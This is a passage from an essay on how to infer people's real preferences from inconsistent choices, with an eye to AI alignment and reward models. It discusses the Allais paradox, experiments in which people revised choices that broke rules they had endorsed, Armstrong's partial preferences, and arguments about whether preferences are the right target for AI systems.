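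The other problem is that several coherent versions may be equally close. The woman could become coherent by giving up cake, or by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Beck suggests breaking the tie with common knowledge about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people.

That works for cake, but consider an annotator who prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing any one of the three preferences makes the set coherent:

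| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

Each repair changes one attitude and ranks a different response first. We can't use a truism about human welfare to decide which of three paragraphs is best. When an analyst can settle the matter with a truism, they are still relying on a normative assumption.

Hausman's verdict relies on the woman's regret and her general concern for her health. An analyst who had seen only her choices between cake and fruit would have no evidence of either, and so could not check whether those choices cohere with her other attitudes.

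### Asking people which choices were mistakes

If outsiders can't tell which choices were mistakes, perhaps the people who made them can. The best-known attempt is by Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility theory one of its standard axiomatic forms. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented him with two choices, and Savage's answers broke his own axioms. The choices are easiest to compare if a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize:

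| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, and also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because a 10% chance of winning feels much the same as an 11% chance. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring Gamble 1 implies that $500,000 has more than 10/11 of the utility of $2,500,000, and preferring Gamble 4 implies that it has less, so no utilities are consistent with both preferences.

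Savage noticed that within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles. He ignored them, which left a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain prize, so he switched to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues think he may simply have acquired a third preference and let it override one of the others. He was free to do that, but someone else could reflect just as carefully and stick with Gambles 1 and 4.

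Many people still break Savage's principle after reading an argument for it. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, showed each person an argument for the pattern they had not chosen, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but economists at Osnabrück have since repeated the test with 147 people who chose for real money. At first 60 of them broke the principle, and 32 of those complied after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had complied at first, 33 broke the principle after reading the argument for Allais's side, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

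So both arguments persuaded people, and an experimenter who had presented only Savage's would have concluded that violations were largely mistakes.

### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) confronted people with their own earlier opinions to avoid preaching to them. In the first stage, 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, looked at rules for choosing between lotteries. The rules were drawn with coloured circles so that nobody knew which lotteries they would apply to. Under one rule, transitivity, if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. For each rule, people decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and their decision could affect their pay. To catch people who would agree to anything, the researchers included reversed rules, such as choosing C over A in the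 same situation.

In the second stage, people chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. In the third, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

People endorsed the six standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time. Endorsing a rule didn't make them any more likely to follow it. What they did about the conflicts is more interesting, especially alongside a later online experiment with 500 people, which tested only independence, the axiom behind the Allais choices:

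| Rule endorsed and then broken | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Six reversed rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their choices without removing the conflict.)

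The first two rows are what one would expect if people regard many violations of sensible rules as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret them this way, but do not claim that violations in general are mistakes. The last two rows are harder to explain this way. Online, people who had endorsed independence revised their choices to fit it exactly as often as people who had endorsed its opposite revised theirs to fit that. Some may just have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. People who did worse on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit independence than to drop it, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either.

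Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for some people contributing many violations and some rules having more questions than others. Overall, people still revised their choices to fit the standard rules more often than to fit the reversed ones. But when the researchers tested each rule separately, the difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and the "irrelevant alternatives" rule, under which someone who picks a lottery from three also picks it when one of the others is removed.

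They then tested the second of these on 451 new people. Those who had endorsed the rule and broken it revised their violations at an average rate of 21%, against 7% for the reversed rule. This confirms that the effect is real, but people left most of their violations uncorrected. Also, 78% of people had endorsed the rule and 51% had endorsed its reverse, so at least 29% had endorsed both.

Bayle and colleagues consider two explanations for why some people don't revise choices that violate independence. People may reject independence on reflection, as Allais did, or they may find it too complicated to see that they have broken it. Results for the dominance rule give some support to the second explanation. Under this rule, people should prefer a lottery that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level. In the laboratory group, 90% endorsed it, more than any other rule, and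 it's hard to imagine a considered preference for the worse lottery. Yet people changed their choices to fit the rule in only 29% of conflicts. Leaving a choice unrevised is therefore weak evidence that someone really wanted it.

Reconsidering may remove more inconsistencies when the decision is of a familiar kind. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 Cornell students the inconsistencies in their answers about hypothetical retirement investments, and the students' revised answers were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms. Greater consistency doesn't show that the revised answers were closer to what the students wanted, because someone told that two answers conflict can remove the conflict by changing either one.

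### Building values from smaller pieces

All these experiments look for a ranking of complete options. Stuart Armstrong, who proved the impossibility result about planners and rewards with Sören Mindermann, has proposed starting instead from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes within a simplified mental model of a situation, ignoring nearly everything else. For example, someone might prefer cake to fruit when thinking about lunch, but prefer having eaten the fruit when thinking about their next medical check-up. The person actually holds both preferences, though neither takes everything about the choice into account.

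This avoids assuming an inner rational agent, since the raw material doesn't have to be complete or consistent. It also fits Thoma's (2023) argument in *Reply to Hausman* that the mental states that best explain people's choices are often partial evaluations, which cover particular aspects of what they are buying rather than the whole basket.

The pieces conflict, and they still have to become a set of values that a machine could use. Armstrong proposes weighing them against each other, guided where possible by the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they cared less about status. Where two pieces contradict each other, a researcher can explain the contradiction in a hypothetical question and ask the person to resolve it. The question should be short, because a long conversation might change the person's values instead of revealing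 them. The researcher can also ask whether some feature ought to matter. For example, a manager whose hiring decisions depend on applicants' race may immediately say that they shouldn't. Armstrong thinks it is better to ask whether particular features are relevant than whether a list of relevant features is complete, because people consider very few possibilities at a time.

In his view, the reasoned verdict overrides other preferences only to the extent that the person cares about being rational. People often keep a view after failing to find the flaw in an argument against it, and that can be sensible because most of us are bad at finding flaws.

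The difficulty is deciding how much weight each preference gets. Suppose cake beats fruit by 3 points on taste and loses by 2 on health. With equal weights, cake wins by 1. If health counts double, fruit wins by 1. The person may have a meta-preference that settles the weights, but people have never thought about most such conflicts, and in those cases the outcome depends on how the researcher combines the preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that he needs assumptions about how to do this. They are again normative, but someone can inspect them one at a time, which is better than assuming that a person's choices are nearly optimal.

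### Judgements about mistakes can be mistaken

Every proposal that relies on people's own verdicts faces a regress. Saying "that was a mistake" is itself behaviour, so it is part of the person's policy, and the theorem about planners and rewards applies to it too. The person may be tired, careless, deferential or confused when they give the verdict. We could ask them whether the verdict was a mistake, but their reply would also be behaviour. An annotator who reliably says the opposite of what they think will also reject a correct description of their preferences.

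This worry is practical as well as logical, because the wording of an explanation can sway people. The Osnabrück experiment moved people towards Savage or Allais depending on which argument they read. Even a neutral invitation to reconsider has to explain the rule, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the explanations in both kinds of experiment as a sort of "education" or "preaching".

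Armstrong responds by looking at how verdicts vary. If someone reaches the same conclusion however a researcher phrases the question, orders the evidence and limits the time, that conclusion is a good candidate for what they think on reflection. If small changes flip it, their preference is probably weak. He expects people like him to mostly agree on whether saving lives should dominate other considerations in medicine, but to reach varied conclusions about population ethics.

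Stable agreement across several wordings is stronger evidence that a verdict is right when the wordings' errors are independent. Suppose each wording leads a person to the wrong verdict 30% of the time, and they give the same verdict under five wordings. If the errors are independent, this result is (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, times as likely when the verdict is right as when it is wrong. If a single bias affects all five wordings equally, the ratio is only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, the same as for one wording. So it is better to choose wordings that would push a confused person in different directions, for instance by giving the best argument for each side, than to paraphrase one question five times. Agreement would also be stronger evidence if it predicted what people did months later, when nobody was asking them to reflect.

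The calculation also assumes that each verdict is right more often than wrong, as we do whenever we take someone's word about themselves. If each were wrong 70% of the time, the same agreement would be equally strong evidence against the shared verdict.

If a person keeps giving different answers to careful, balanced versions of the same question, the natural conclusion is that they have no settled preference, and the analyst should stop looking for one.

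### Whether preferences are the right target

Some philosophers and AI researchers think a machine shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), points out that people can prefer things that harm them or others, and that people with few opportunities may lower their expectations until they prefer what they can get. Better information removes some of these preferences, but a well-informed person can still be spiteful. Gabriel would rather look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

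Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are not basic even for one person, because people construct them from values and reasons, and a comparison discards most of that content. If an annotator prefers A to B, the record doesn't show whether A was more honest or just more polite. A machine that learns only the resulting score has little information about what to do when honesty and politeness conflict. Some values may also be *incommensurable*, meaning there is no common scale for trading one off against another. The child who couldn't choose between a bicycle and a pony might have found the comparison difficult, or there might have been no correct answer. A model with a single utility for each option has to treat the child's indecision as near-equality, and more data about the child's choices won't change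 that, because the model can't represent incommensurable options.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than preferences, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. We already judge doctors and accountants largely by the standards of their roles. For example, we expect accountants to obey the law, even though this sometimes means refusing what a client wants.

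It's a good argument against making preferences the whole target, but a weaker one against learning them, because part of an assistant's job is to find out what the person it is helping wants. Standards can forbid fraud and require honesty, but an assistant can't learn from them whether a particular user wants the aisle seat.

For that purpose, an assistant may not need a true and complete ranking. It can work with preferences that are roughly right for one kind of decision under ordinary conditions. If someone reliably picks the earlier train, says they like arriving early, and doesn't complain when the assistant books it, the assistant has enough information, whether or not this reflects a deep fact about their utility function. The analyst can accurately describe this as regularising the data, in the sense of Infante and colleagues. Where the answers are unstable, as with the mug, the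 assistant can ask or leave the choice open.

How useful this approximation is depends on what happens when it is wrong. A bad train booking does little harm, and the user will notice it. The doctor with the unconscious patient has no one to ask and can't undo the treatment, so it matters a great deal whether the regularised preferences resemble anything the patient cared about. Reward models are also applied less locally than the reply requires, because developers use them to train systems that will answer questions no annotator considered, for people who were never annotators.
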